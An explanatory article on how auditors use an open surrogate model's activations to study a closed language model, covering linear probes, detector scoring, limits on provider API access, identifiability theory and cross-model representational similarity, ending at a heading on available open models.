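# Reading a surrogate model's activations to audit a closed language model

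## Why auditors read a second model in place of a closed one

Auditors and researchers sometimes study a closed language model by looking inside a different, open one. The closed model's provider sells access to its answers but keeps its weights (the network's learned numbers) private. Many tools for looking inside a language model need those weights, or at least the activations, which are the vectors (lists of numbers) that the network computes at each layer as it processes text. An auditor who has neither can download an open model, give it the same question and documents along with the closed model's answer, and treat the open model's activations as evidence. The closed model is called the target model and the open one the surrogate model, though the surrogate is also called a proxy, observer, inspector or analyzer in some papers.

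Suppose an investment fund uses a closed model to answer questions about company filings. An analyst uploads a utility's annual report and asks how far the company's emissions fell between 2019 and 2023. The model answers "18 percent". That figure is on page 40 of the report, but it also appeared in several newspapers, which may have been in the model's training data. The fund's auditor wants to know whether the answer came from the report or from memory. This answer is correct either way. But if the utility restates its figures next year, or the fund uploads a report that no newspaper covered, a model that answers from memory will produce an old number or an invented one.

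Most of the research relevant to this case is about hallucination detection, and "hallucination" covers two different failures. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish faithfulness, which is support from the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. An answer can meet either standard without meeting the other. The fund's "18 percent" meets both, so even a perfect hallucination detector would not flag it, and the auditor would still not know where it came from.

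### How a transformer turns text into activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Among the seven open models that Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, used as surrogates, the stack ran from 24 to 42 layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes on the sum. This running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $l$ of a typical model does the following at token position $t$:

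$$\mathbf{u}_t^{l} = \mathbf{h}_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(\mathbf{h}_1^{l-1}, \dots, \mathbf{h}_t^{l-1}), \qquad \mathbf{h}_t^{l} = \mathbf{u}_t^{l} + \mathrm{FF}^{l}(\mathbf{u}_t^{l})$$

The first term, $\mathrm{Attn}$, comes from the attention heads, the only step that moves information between token positions. Each head gives the current token and every earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and brings the weighted average of their vectors to the current position. While the model is producing "18", a head may put most of its weight on the figure from page 40. The second term, $\mathrm{FF}$, comes from the feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Researchers have traced much of a model's recall of stored facts to these layers, and Singh and colleagues use the size of the feed-forward output as a rough gauge of how much memory contributes.

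After the last layer the model converts the vector into logits, one score $z_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{z_w}}$$

A language model generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process for the next one. The same network can also run over existing text, computing activations and probabilities at every position without choosing any tokens, which is called teacher forcing. This makes a surrogate reading possible because an open model can process the words "18 percent" in the place where the closed model wrote them.

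With the target's weights, the fund's auditor could inspect the attention from "18" back to page 40 and the feed-forward layers in between. Inspection alone would still not show what the answer depends on, since a head can attend to a token that has no effect on the answer.

### Probes, and how papers score them

Nobody can read a vector of several thousand numbers by eye, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to do it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of an English–French translation model carries information about which language the input is in. The probe predicts the language from that layer's activations, and a training procedure compares its predictions with the right answers and adjusts the probe until its error stops falling. If the error settles at a low value, the activations carry the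 information, because otherwise the error would stay high.

Many probes are linear. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a typical one. Its label is whether a model's input exposes it to an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in material the model will process. The probe takes the residual-stream vector $\mathbf{h}$ at a single token position, before the model has produced any output, and computes

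$$z = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability of exposure. Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ comes out near 1 for exposed inputs and near 0 for clean ones. Each layer gets its own probe, because a label that is easy to recover at one depth may be hard to recover at another.

A working probe shows that activations correlate with a label. *Representation in large language models* sets a further requirement, that the network itself can use the information. A probe for "this answer came from the report" might pick up the answer's length or phrasing, which has nothing to do with how the model arrived at the figure. With a surrogate, the correlation is even weaker evidence of how the answer was produced, because the activations come from a network that did not write it.

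The usual score for a probe is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three unsupported answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two supported answers 0.6 and 0.2. The unsupported answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one unsupported and one supported answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

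Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, prefer AUC because it does not depend on the alarm threshold and works well when one class is much rarer than the other. But AUC alone does not show an auditor what share of alarms will be false. Singh and colleagues cite hallucination rates of 5 to 20 percent on domain-specific tasks in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents placed in its input. At the lower rate, a detector that catches four in five unsupported answers and wrongly flags one in five good ones would raise 23 alarms per 100 answers, 19 of them false.

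### What closed models return in late 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, sorts detectors by the access they need to the model that wrote the answer. Black-box detectors use only text, grey-box detectors can also use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, and white-box detectors can add internal signals such as hidden states and attention maps. The comparison used open models, so all three kinds of detector could work on answers from the same generator. More access raised the best performance a detector could reach, but it did not reliably produce a gain. An auditor with only text is therefore at a disadvantage, though not always a large one.

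The commercial APIs of closed models mostly offer black-box access, with some grey-box access. Under the migration rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for token probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to `none`, which turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra, the company's strongest model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. An auditor may therefore be able to get probabilities from those three with reasoning off, but the client may not run them that way.

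Developers who call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software kit can't get the models' probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for them and always leaves the field empty.

Google documents a way to get log probabilities from Gemini, but users report that some newer models do not return them. Google Cloud's API reference lists one parameter that returns the log probabilities of the output tokens and another that sets how many alternative tokens are returned at each position. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* recommends using log probabilities to check how well retrieved documents support an answer. On Google's developer forum, however, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, while the older 2.5 Flash did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled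 for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message to the same effect for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and the poster said the feature had worked until that day. A third complaint, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, concerns Google's newer programming interface, which seems to lack the fields altogether. Support may have changed since these reports, so anyone planning an audit around Gemini's probabilities should first send a test request to the exact model version.

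The providers also withhold the model's reasoning, the text that current models generate before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on the newer Claude models it is off by default. The response then contains an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers can pass back in later turns but cannot read. On several models, a request to write out the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Google returns summaries of Gemini's thoughts, and OpenAI's API offers the reasoning tokens in encrypted form. The visible question and answer may therefore be only part of the text that the target processed, which is a source of error when a surrogate reads only the visible part.

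### The auditor's options

The direct solution is to get the closed model's activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for this because white-box access lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently, interpret the model's internals and fine-tune it to bring out hidden capabilities, none of which works well through a text interface. The paper also argues that providers could grant such access without leaking the weights, for instance by letting auditors work on secure premises.

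Regulators and providers have since moved some way in this direction. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. In September 2026 *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Whether embedded evaluators can read activations will depend on the terms. The fund's auditor is neither appointed by the Commission nor embedded at Anthropic, and so has only the access a paying customer gets.

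Where the API returns probabilities, the auditor can ask the question twice, with and without the report, and compare how likely the answer was. Write $a$ for the answer, $q$ for the question and $D$ for the report:

$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid q, D) - \log p(a \mid q)$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means that the report made the answer more likely. A value near zero is harder to interpret. If the model already gives "18 percent" a high probability without the report, adding the report can hardly raise it, whether or not the model uses page 40. Google's parameters also return probabilities only for the tokens that the model outputs and a limited number of alternatives. If the run without the report produces "20 percent", the auditor can find the probability of "18" only when it is among those alternatives.

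Repeated sampling needs only the model's text output. SelfCheckGPT, one of the black-box methods in Li and colleagues' benchmark, draws several answers to the same question and checks whether they support or contradict the first one. This helps catch invented details, which tend to vary between samples. It does little for the fund's auditor, because a well-memorised figure can be as stable as a copied one.

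Repeated queries are more useful if the auditor changes the document, replacing 18 with 23 throughout the report before asking again. If the answer changes to 23, the model followed the report on that run; if it stays at 18, it did not. This is probably the best test of the fund's question without internal access, and an auditor who can still query the target should try it before reading a second model's activations. But the result concerns a new run on an altered document, in which the new figure may conflict with others that the auditor missed. The provider may also have retired the model version that gave the original answer, and making several queries per answer becomes expensive over a log of many thousands of answers.

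For a large log, a text classifier takes less compute. This is a model, usually a small one, trained to judge whether a document supports a claim. It needs one pass over each stored answer and no access to the target.

A surrogate works on the same stored text as a plain text classifier, at a similar cost. Singh and colleagues feed the source document, the question and the answer through an open model of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, collect its attention patterns and other internal measurements, and use a trained classifier to decide whether the answer is a hallucination. They list three situations in which reading the generator itself is impossible or impractical: the generator is a closed API, the system sends its requests to several different models, or the generator is so large that running it again for detection would double the cost. The surrogate works the same way in all three because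 the method never runs or reads the generator. However, auditors still need a reason to use a surrogate instead of a plain text classifier, and Singh and colleagues' detector does not fully separate the two, because one of its eighteen groups of signals is the score of an existing text classifier.

### Three claims that a surrogate reading may support

An auditor who reports that "the surrogate's activations indicate a problem" could mean one of several things. They call for different evidence.

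The most modest claim is about the text. Singh and colleagues make such a claim when they treat hallucination as mainly a matter of how well the answer fits the source, whichever model wrote it. Their detector need not resemble GPT-4 in any way to flag its answers. An auditor can confirm or refute the claim with human labels on a sample of answers. The relevant comparison is with a text-only baseline, a detector that uses the same text but no activations from a generative model. For the fund, a claim of this kind would be that the report does not support "18 percent", but the report does support that figure.

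A surrogate's activations can also help predict the target's behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether a second model would answer a question correctly. For example, they used Llama-3.1-8B's activations to predict which questions Qwen2.5-7B would get right. On ordinary test sets, these external probes often did about as well as self-probes, which use the target's own activations. An auditor can check such predictions on a closed model because the check requires only the target's answers to new questions. The fund could use such a probe to find the filings its model is likely to get wrong.

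The strongest claim is that the target was retrieving a stored fact while it produced "18 percent". Ashuach and colleagues distinguish the public information in a question, which any capable model can extract, from private information, which depends on one model's own weights, such as whether it has managed to retrieve something from memory. They tested for private information using questions that one model answered correctly and the other answered wrongly. On factual questions, probes that read a model's own activations did modestly better than probes that read the other model's, but they had no advantage in mathematics. Verifying a claim about retrieval requires the target's activations, which the fund's auditor does not have. Outsiders can at most test the substitution on pairs of open models and argue by analogy. The analogy is weakest for the fund's question, because the surrogate's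 training data may not have included the newspapers that printed the figure. In that case, the surrogate's activations would point to page 40 regardless of what had happened inside the target.

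## What must be true for one model's activations to stand for another's

A surrogate's activations depend on the text and on the surrogate's own weights. Whether an auditor can use them as evidence about a different network depends on what kind of information the claim requires. Ashuach and colleagues treat the activations $\mathbf{h}$ that a model computes while reading a question as a combination of public information, which any capable model can extract, and private information, which depends on one model's own weights:

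$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{z}_{\text{public}} \oplus \mathbf{z}_{\text{private}}$$

The public part includes the question's subject and the types of people and places it mentions, and the private part can include the model's confidence in its reasoning. Ashuach and colleagues want to predict correct answers, so they count only the private states that help them do so. The distinction also works for other labels, such as whether "18 percent" came from the report or from memory. The formula is an assumption about what activations contain, and it provides no method for separating the two parts of a given vector.

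When the fund's auditor runs a surrogate over the question, the report and the answer, the activations contain public information about that text and the surrogate's private information, but none of the target's. The surrogate's private information may still help, because models with overlapping training data tend to memorise many of the same facts. If the surrogate has memorised the utility's emissions figure, the target probably has too. But this reasoning fails for facts that only one of the two models has learned, and the auditor cannot tell from the surrogate's activations which facts those are.

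A claim about the text requires only public information. A prediction of the target's behaviour can also use whatever the two models' memories have in common. A claim about the target's internal state requires the target's private information, or a good reason to believe that the surrogate's state matches it. That reason could be mathematical, if a model's outputs constrained its activations tightly enough, or it could come from measurements of how similar real models are.

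### How much the text can reveal about the target

Let $T$ be the text that the auditor gives to the surrogate, $S$ the surrogate reading, and $Z$ the part of the target's internal state that the auditor cares about. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another by their mutual information $I$, in bits. Once the auditor has fixed the surrogate, $S$ depends on nothing but $T$, so

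$$I(Z;S) \le I(Z;T)$$

By the data-processing inequality, processing the text cannot extract more information about $Z$ than the text contains. Suppose two versions of the target model both answer "18 percent" in identical words. One retrieved the figure from newspapers in its training data, and the other copied it from page 40. The surrogate receives the same tokens either way, so it computes the same activations. If the two versions are equally likely to have written the answer, the auditor needs one bit of information to tell them apart, and the activations provide none.

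The wording of an answer can sometimes hint at whether the target drew on memory or on the report. Suppose the target writes "about 18 percent" in 30 percent of its answers from memory and in 10 percent of its answers from the report. If both sources are equally common, checking for the word "about" gives the auditor roughly 0.05 bits of the one bit needed to identify the source. If the text contains no other clue, no surrogate's activations can provide more than that, however many layers the auditor probes.

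The inequality limits how much information a reading can contain, but not how easy that information is to use. The text of a long annual report determines whether the report supports a figure, but a simple classifier probably couldn't work this out from word counts. A surrogate turns the same text into vectors from which a linear probe may be able to read the answer. A surrogate can therefore be useful for claims about the text even though it adds no information.

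Nor does the inequality alone rule out claims about the target's state, because the text may reveal a great deal about $Z$ to someone who knows the target. Apart from small rounding differences between runs, a transformer's activations are a fixed function of its weights and its tokens. Sampling adds chance when the model picks a token, but the token it picks then becomes part of the text. If $W$ stands for the target's weights and $T$ includes everything the target processed,

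$$Z = F(T, W)$$

An auditor with the weights could recover $Z$ by running the target over $T$ with teacher forcing. Here the auditor has the whole input but not the weights. The two versions of the target in the example must have different weights, since the same weights would have produced the same state from the same text. If part of the input is hidden, such as the withheld reasoning or a system prompt the auditor never saw, even a single set of weights can reach the same visible answer through different states.

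An auditor who reads a surrogate computes $F_S(T, W_S)$, with the surrogate's own architecture and weights, and relies on the relevant part of the result agreeing with $F(T, W)$ or on a known rule that translates between them. *Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) distinguishes a conventional surrogate, which imitates only a model's outputs, from a structured one, which also approximates the model's internal organisation. Its method for building a structured surrogate requires the target's hidden states. Auditors of closed models can compare only outputs, so they would like to know whether two networks with the same outputs must have similar activations.

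### Identical outputs fix the last layer up to a linear map

For the last layer the answer is yes, under strict conditions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, divide a model into a function $\mathbf{f}$ that turns the text $x$ into the final vector $\mathbf{f}(x)$ and a function $\mathbf{g}$ that assigns a vector $\mathbf{g}(y)$ to each possible next token $y$. The logit of a token is the inner product of the two vectors, so

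$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\mathbf{f}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{g}(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\mathbf{f}(x)^{\top}\mathbf{g}(y')\right)}$$

Now take a second model, with functions $\mathbf{f}'$ and $\mathbf{g}'$, that gives exactly the same probabilities for every text and every token. For any two tokens $a$ and $b$, the ratio $p(a \mid x)/p(b \mid x)$ must be the same in both models. The denominators cancel in the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

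$$\left(\mathbf{g}(a)-\mathbf{g}(b)\right)^{\top}\mathbf{f}(x) = \left(\mathbf{g}'(a)-\mathbf{g}'(b)\right)^{\top}\mathbf{f}'(x)$$

Suppose that all these vectors have $M$ dimensions. Choose $M$ pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, and make the differences the columns of two matrices, $\mathbf{L}$ for the first model and $\mathbf{L}'$ for the second. The $M$ equations then become one, and inverting $\mathbf{L}^{\top}$ solves it:

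$$\mathbf{L}^{\top}\mathbf{f}(x) = \mathbf{L}'^{\top}\mathbf{f}'(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbf{f}(x) = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{f}'(x), \qquad \mathbf{A} = (\mathbf{L}^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{L}'^{\top}$$

The matrix $\mathbf{A}$ is invertible and does not depend on $x$, so one linear map converts the second model's last-layer vector into the first's for every text. The diversity condition is the requirement that enough independent token pairs exist. Meeting it takes at least $M+1$ tokens, and language models have many more. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

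A linear probe survives this kind of map. If the direction $\mathbf{w}$ reads some label from the first model, then $\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{w}$ reads the same value from the second, because $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{f}'(x) = (\mathbf{A}^{\top}\mathbf{w})^{\top}\mathbf{f}'(x)$. But the original direction $\mathbf{w}$ may give a wrong reading. Take a target with two-dimensional vectors and three possible next tokens, and a surrogate that is the same model with every vector turned by 90 degrees:

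| | Target | Surrogate | Logit in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer vector for the text | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | |
| Token "18" | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Token "20" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Token "23" | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 |

Both models give "18" a probability of 84 percent, "20" 11 percent and "23" 4 percent, and they would agree on every other text. A probe with the direction (1, 0) reads 1 from the target's vector and 0 from the surrogate's. Turning the probe by the same 90 degrees would correct the reading. But the outputs would have been the same for any angle, so the auditor cannot use them to work out how far to turn it.

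An auditor can avoid the rotation problem by training a new probe on the surrogate's own activations, but this requires labels. People can label claims about the text by reading the documents. Labels for what the target retrieved would have to come from its activations or from experiments on it, such as changing the figure on page 40 and asking again.

An audit does not meet the theorem's conditions. No closed model and open model give exactly the same probabilities for every text. Models from different developers usually divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities cover different sets of outcomes. The auditor also may not know the target's dimension. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the requirement of equal dimensions and find that the linear relation then holds only between subspaces, the parts of each model's vectors that affect the probabilities.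 Anything outside those parts can differ freely. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in every model with a given output distribution or in none of them. One such property is whether a linear probe can separate texts by whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" to "Is the text written in English?"

The restriction to the last layer is more serious for the fund's question. Because $\mathbf{L}^{\top}\mathbf{f}(x) = \log$-probability ratios, anyone with the full set of token probabilities already has the last-layer vector, up to a fixed linear map. The theorem therefore covers the layer that the outputs already reveal the most about. Two networks could compute the same final vector in different ways, one by attending to page 40 and the other by using facts stored in its feed-forward layers. Extending the theory to earlier layers would first require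 identifiability results for them, which Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues describe as an open problem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025).

If the fund's question means "would the answer have changed with the report?", however, an auditor whose surrogate had identical outputs could answer it without looking at activations. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every text would also respond in the same way to a report in which someone had replaced 18 with 23, so the surrogate's behaviour would show whether the closed model's answer would change.

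Roeder and colleagues also measured how closely trained networks approach the ideal. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations of two sets of vectors that make them correlate most strongly. A mean correlation of 1 indicates that one set is a linear transformation of the other, and 0 that they have no linear relation. In image models, the correlation rose with more training data and wider networks. For language, they ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and compared each pair of models at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers had much higher correlations than the earlier layers, as the theory would suggest. This is encouraging for the last layer, although all four models belong to one developer's model family. The weaker match at earlier layers is a problem for auditors who want to carry results from the middle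 of one network to another.

### Nearly identical outputs do not guarantee similar activations

In practice an auditor can hope at most for a surrogate whose outputs are close to the target's. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over texts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}$$

KL divergence weights each token by its probability under the first model, so disagreements about unlikely tokens count for little. Suppose two models both give "18" a probability of 99.8 percent. The first gives "20" 0.19 percent and "23" 0.01 percent, and the second swaps those two probabilities. Their KL divergence is only about 0.005. But the linear map in the last section came from log-ratios between token probabilities, and the log-ratio of "20" to "23" is 2.9 in the first model and −2.9 in the second. The two models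 can therefore arrange their vectors quite differently.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have almost the same output probabilities even when no linear map connects their text vectors. In the first model, they give every token a vector of the same length but a different direction, and give each text a vector that is closest in angle to its most likely token's vector. To build the second model, they shuffle the vectors among the tokens, then move each text's vector, keeping its length and its angle to the most likely token's vector. Each text still has the same most likely token in both models, but the shuffle changes which tokens have neighbouring vectors, and for some shuffles no linear map connects the two models' text vectors. Lengthening the token vectors pushes the most likely token's probability towards 1 in both models, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while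 the text vectors stay where they are. In a simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

A proof that such pairs exist does not show that training produces them, so Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one run, the pictures of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships; in another, between those of automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Equally good models can therefore arrange their classes differently. The experiment does not show this for models with nearly identical outputs, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Two dimensions also leave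 little room for ten classes, whereas language models have thousands of dimensions. In a separate test on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

Guaranteeing that models with similar outputs have similar representations requires a distance that is sensitive to differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues propose one that compares two models' log-probabilities, after rescaling, and measures how much the differences vary across texts and across tokens. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity of the models' representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions in the representations. The bound is therefore informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$. For the two-dimensional image models, this threshold is 0.25, and the pair with the rearranged trucks had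 a distance of about 1.55. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 0.0001.

In follow-up work, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. Write $\mathbf{u}(x)$ for the list of a model's logits, shifted so that their mean is zero. The squared logit distance is the average squared difference between the two lists:

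$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert \mathbf{u}(x) - \mathbf{u}'(x)\rVert^2$$

The mean canonical correlation between the two models' last-layer vectors is provably at least $1 - d_{\text{logit}}^2/(M\mu)$, where $\mu$ measures how much the logits vary along the weakest of the $M$ directions they use. Unlike the result for KL divergence, this guarantee covers models that are close but not identical, though it still requires both models to have the same number of dimensions.

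KL divergence does limit the logit distance if every token always has a probability of at least some $\tau > 0$, but the limit is very loose:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ is at most 1 in 100,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 53 million. An average divergence of 0.001, which would be remarkably small for two separate models, would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 53,000.

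A network trained to imitate another's outputs can perform as well without encoding the same information in a form that a linear classifier can read. In 2026 Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of birds from pictures and to encode an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest, in a linearly readable form. They then trained student networks of the same architecture to imitate the teacher's outputs. Students trained with KL divergence recognised the birds with 93 percent accuracy, slightly better than the teacher's 91 percent. But linear classifiers could read the attribute from these students' activations in only 6 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for the teacher and about 3 percent for guessing. For students trained to minimise differences in logits, the figure was 72 or 75 percent, depending on the formula.

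An auditor who trains a surrogate on the target's outputs could run into the same problem. Fitting new probes to the surrogate would not fix it, since the classifiers in this experiment were already fitted to the students' own activations. The result may not generalise, because the networks classified images and had ten-dimensional last layers, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than those trained on KL divergence itself, so the experiment does not compare students whose outputs are equally close to the teacher's. Even so, it gives auditors a reason to test whether a surrogate contains the information they want instead of inferring it from matching answers. Switching to logit distance would require logits for the whole vocabulary, which a commercial API that returns probabilities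 for only a few alternatives does not provide.

### How alike separately trained models are

Theory doesn't guarantee in general that separately trained models will learn similar representations, but they might. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even across text and images. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) suggests that identifiability results could help explain this convergence. If the hypothesis held in a strong form, a capable open model would be a natural stand-in for a closed one. Researchers have since narrowed the hypothesis considerably.

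Much depends on how they measure similarity. One of Huh and colleagues' measures, mutual $k$-nearest neighbours, ignores coordinates. For each item in a test set, it finds the $k$ closest items in each model's representation and computes what share of them the two models have in common:

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)\rvert}{k}$$

A nearest-neighbour measure gives a sentence a score of 0.4 if four of its ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in another. Rotating one model's vectors doesn't change the score because it preserves the distances between them. Other measures, such as centered kernel alignment, compare the numerical similarities between items across the whole set.

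Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that large models can look alike by chance. Several popular measures score unrelated vectors above zero, and the score rises with the ratio of dimensions to test items. The neighbour measure is much less vulnerable. With ten neighbours and 1,001 items, unrelated vectors score 1 percent on average, whatever the number of dimensions. Depth adds another bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs, so even if the models are unrelated, the best match will score above the chance average.

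Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one model, so that its vector for one item was paired with the other model's vector for a different item. They repeated the whole search for the best pair of layers on shuffled data many times to see how high the score can get when there is no relation. After this correction, most of the convergence in the global measures disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, but agreement about how far apart those neighbours are did not. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that performance is linked to similarity only on the neighbour measure.

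Gröger and colleagues concluded that only local structure converges. But their local and global measures differed in more than scale, as You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out. The neighbour measure asks only which items are related, while the global measures also depend on numerical distances or similarities. For a fairer comparison, You and colleagues built a global measure that ignores distances. In each model they find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and count how many links two models share. They then make the local and the global measure stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

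$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log d - \log d' \rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are the two models' distances for that pair of items, after normalisation, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. At the tolerant setting of $\tau = 1$, a pair that is twice as far apart in one model still gets a weight of 0.5. At $\tau = 0.01$, a mismatch of just 1 percent reduces the weight to 0.37.

When the comparison ignored distances, vision and language models still agreed after correction for chance, and their agreement generally rose with capacity, both among neighbours and across the whole tree. As the tolerance shrank, agreement fell and the trend with capacity flattened. The same pattern appeared with video and text. Models seem to converge on which things are related, but much less on the exact geometry.

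This gives moderate support to surrogate readings that make claims about the text. If two models place the same passages near each other, a detector that works with one model's activations has a fair chance of working with the other's after retraining. You and your colleagues compared models of different kinds of data, and two language models reading the same sentence may well agree more. But a high score between language models would not establish that they share private information. The scores average over many items and dimensions, and most of what they measure may be public, such as the topic of each passage. Two models with 4,096 dimensions could match perfectly along all but one direction and still have a mean canonical correlation above 0.999. If the unmatched direction indicated whether the model had retrieved a fact, the one difference that matters to the fund would barely affect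 the score.

### Learned maps need vectors from the target

For two open models, researchers can estimate a translation directly. They run both models over the same $n$ texts, collect the activations $\mathbf{h}_T(x_i)$ from one and $\mathbf{h}_S(x_i)$ from the other, and look for the matrix that best predicts the first from the second:

$$\hat{\mathbf{A}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{A}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \mathbf{h}_T(x_i) - \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{h}_S(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

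Roeder and colleagues illustrate linear identifiability in this way, by fitting a map between two small trained language models. Unlike the theorem, the method can be used on any layer and on models of different sizes, and the error on new texts shows how well it works. A good map can also transfer a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If $\mathbf{h}_T = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{h}_S$, then adding $\mathbf{v}$ to the surrogate's activations corresponds to adding $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{v}$ to the target's.

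The auditor cannot fit the map without the target's activations, because the sum contains $\mathbf{h}_T(x_i)$. The formula from the identifiability proof also requires information about the target, because $\mathbf{A} = (\mathbf{L}^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{L}'^{\top}$ contains the token vectors of both models. The auditor cannot reuse a map between two open models either. Each network's coordinates depend on its own training run, as the 90-degree rotation illustrates, so a map into one model's coordinates does not show how to map into another's.

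*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) presents a method for translating between text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector, without any pairs of vectors for the same passage. The method learns a translation that makes one model's vectors, as a group, resemble the other's, and that brings each vector back close to its starting point when it is translated there and back. It doesn't require knowing which text produced each of the target's vectors, but it still requires a collection of those vectors, and a closed chat model returns only text. A provider's embedding service would not supply them if it uses a separate model.

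Even an accurate map would leave the fund's question open. Suppose a one-time research agreement gave the auditor enough of the target's activations to fit $\hat{\mathbf{A}}$, and the map predicted the target's activations well on most texts. The auditor could then translate the surrogate's activations for "18 percent" into the target's coordinates. The result would still be computed from the text and the surrogate's weights, so it could not show that the target had memorised the figure.

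## Choosing the surrogate and feeding it the same text

An auditor who accepts these limits still has to choose an open model as the surrogate. It needs to process the source text well if the auditor wants to make claims about the text, and to have roughly the same knowledge as the target if the auditor wants to predict the target's behaviour. Choosing a close relative of the target also makes it easier to defend an argument by analogy about the target's internal state.

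### Open models available in late 2026

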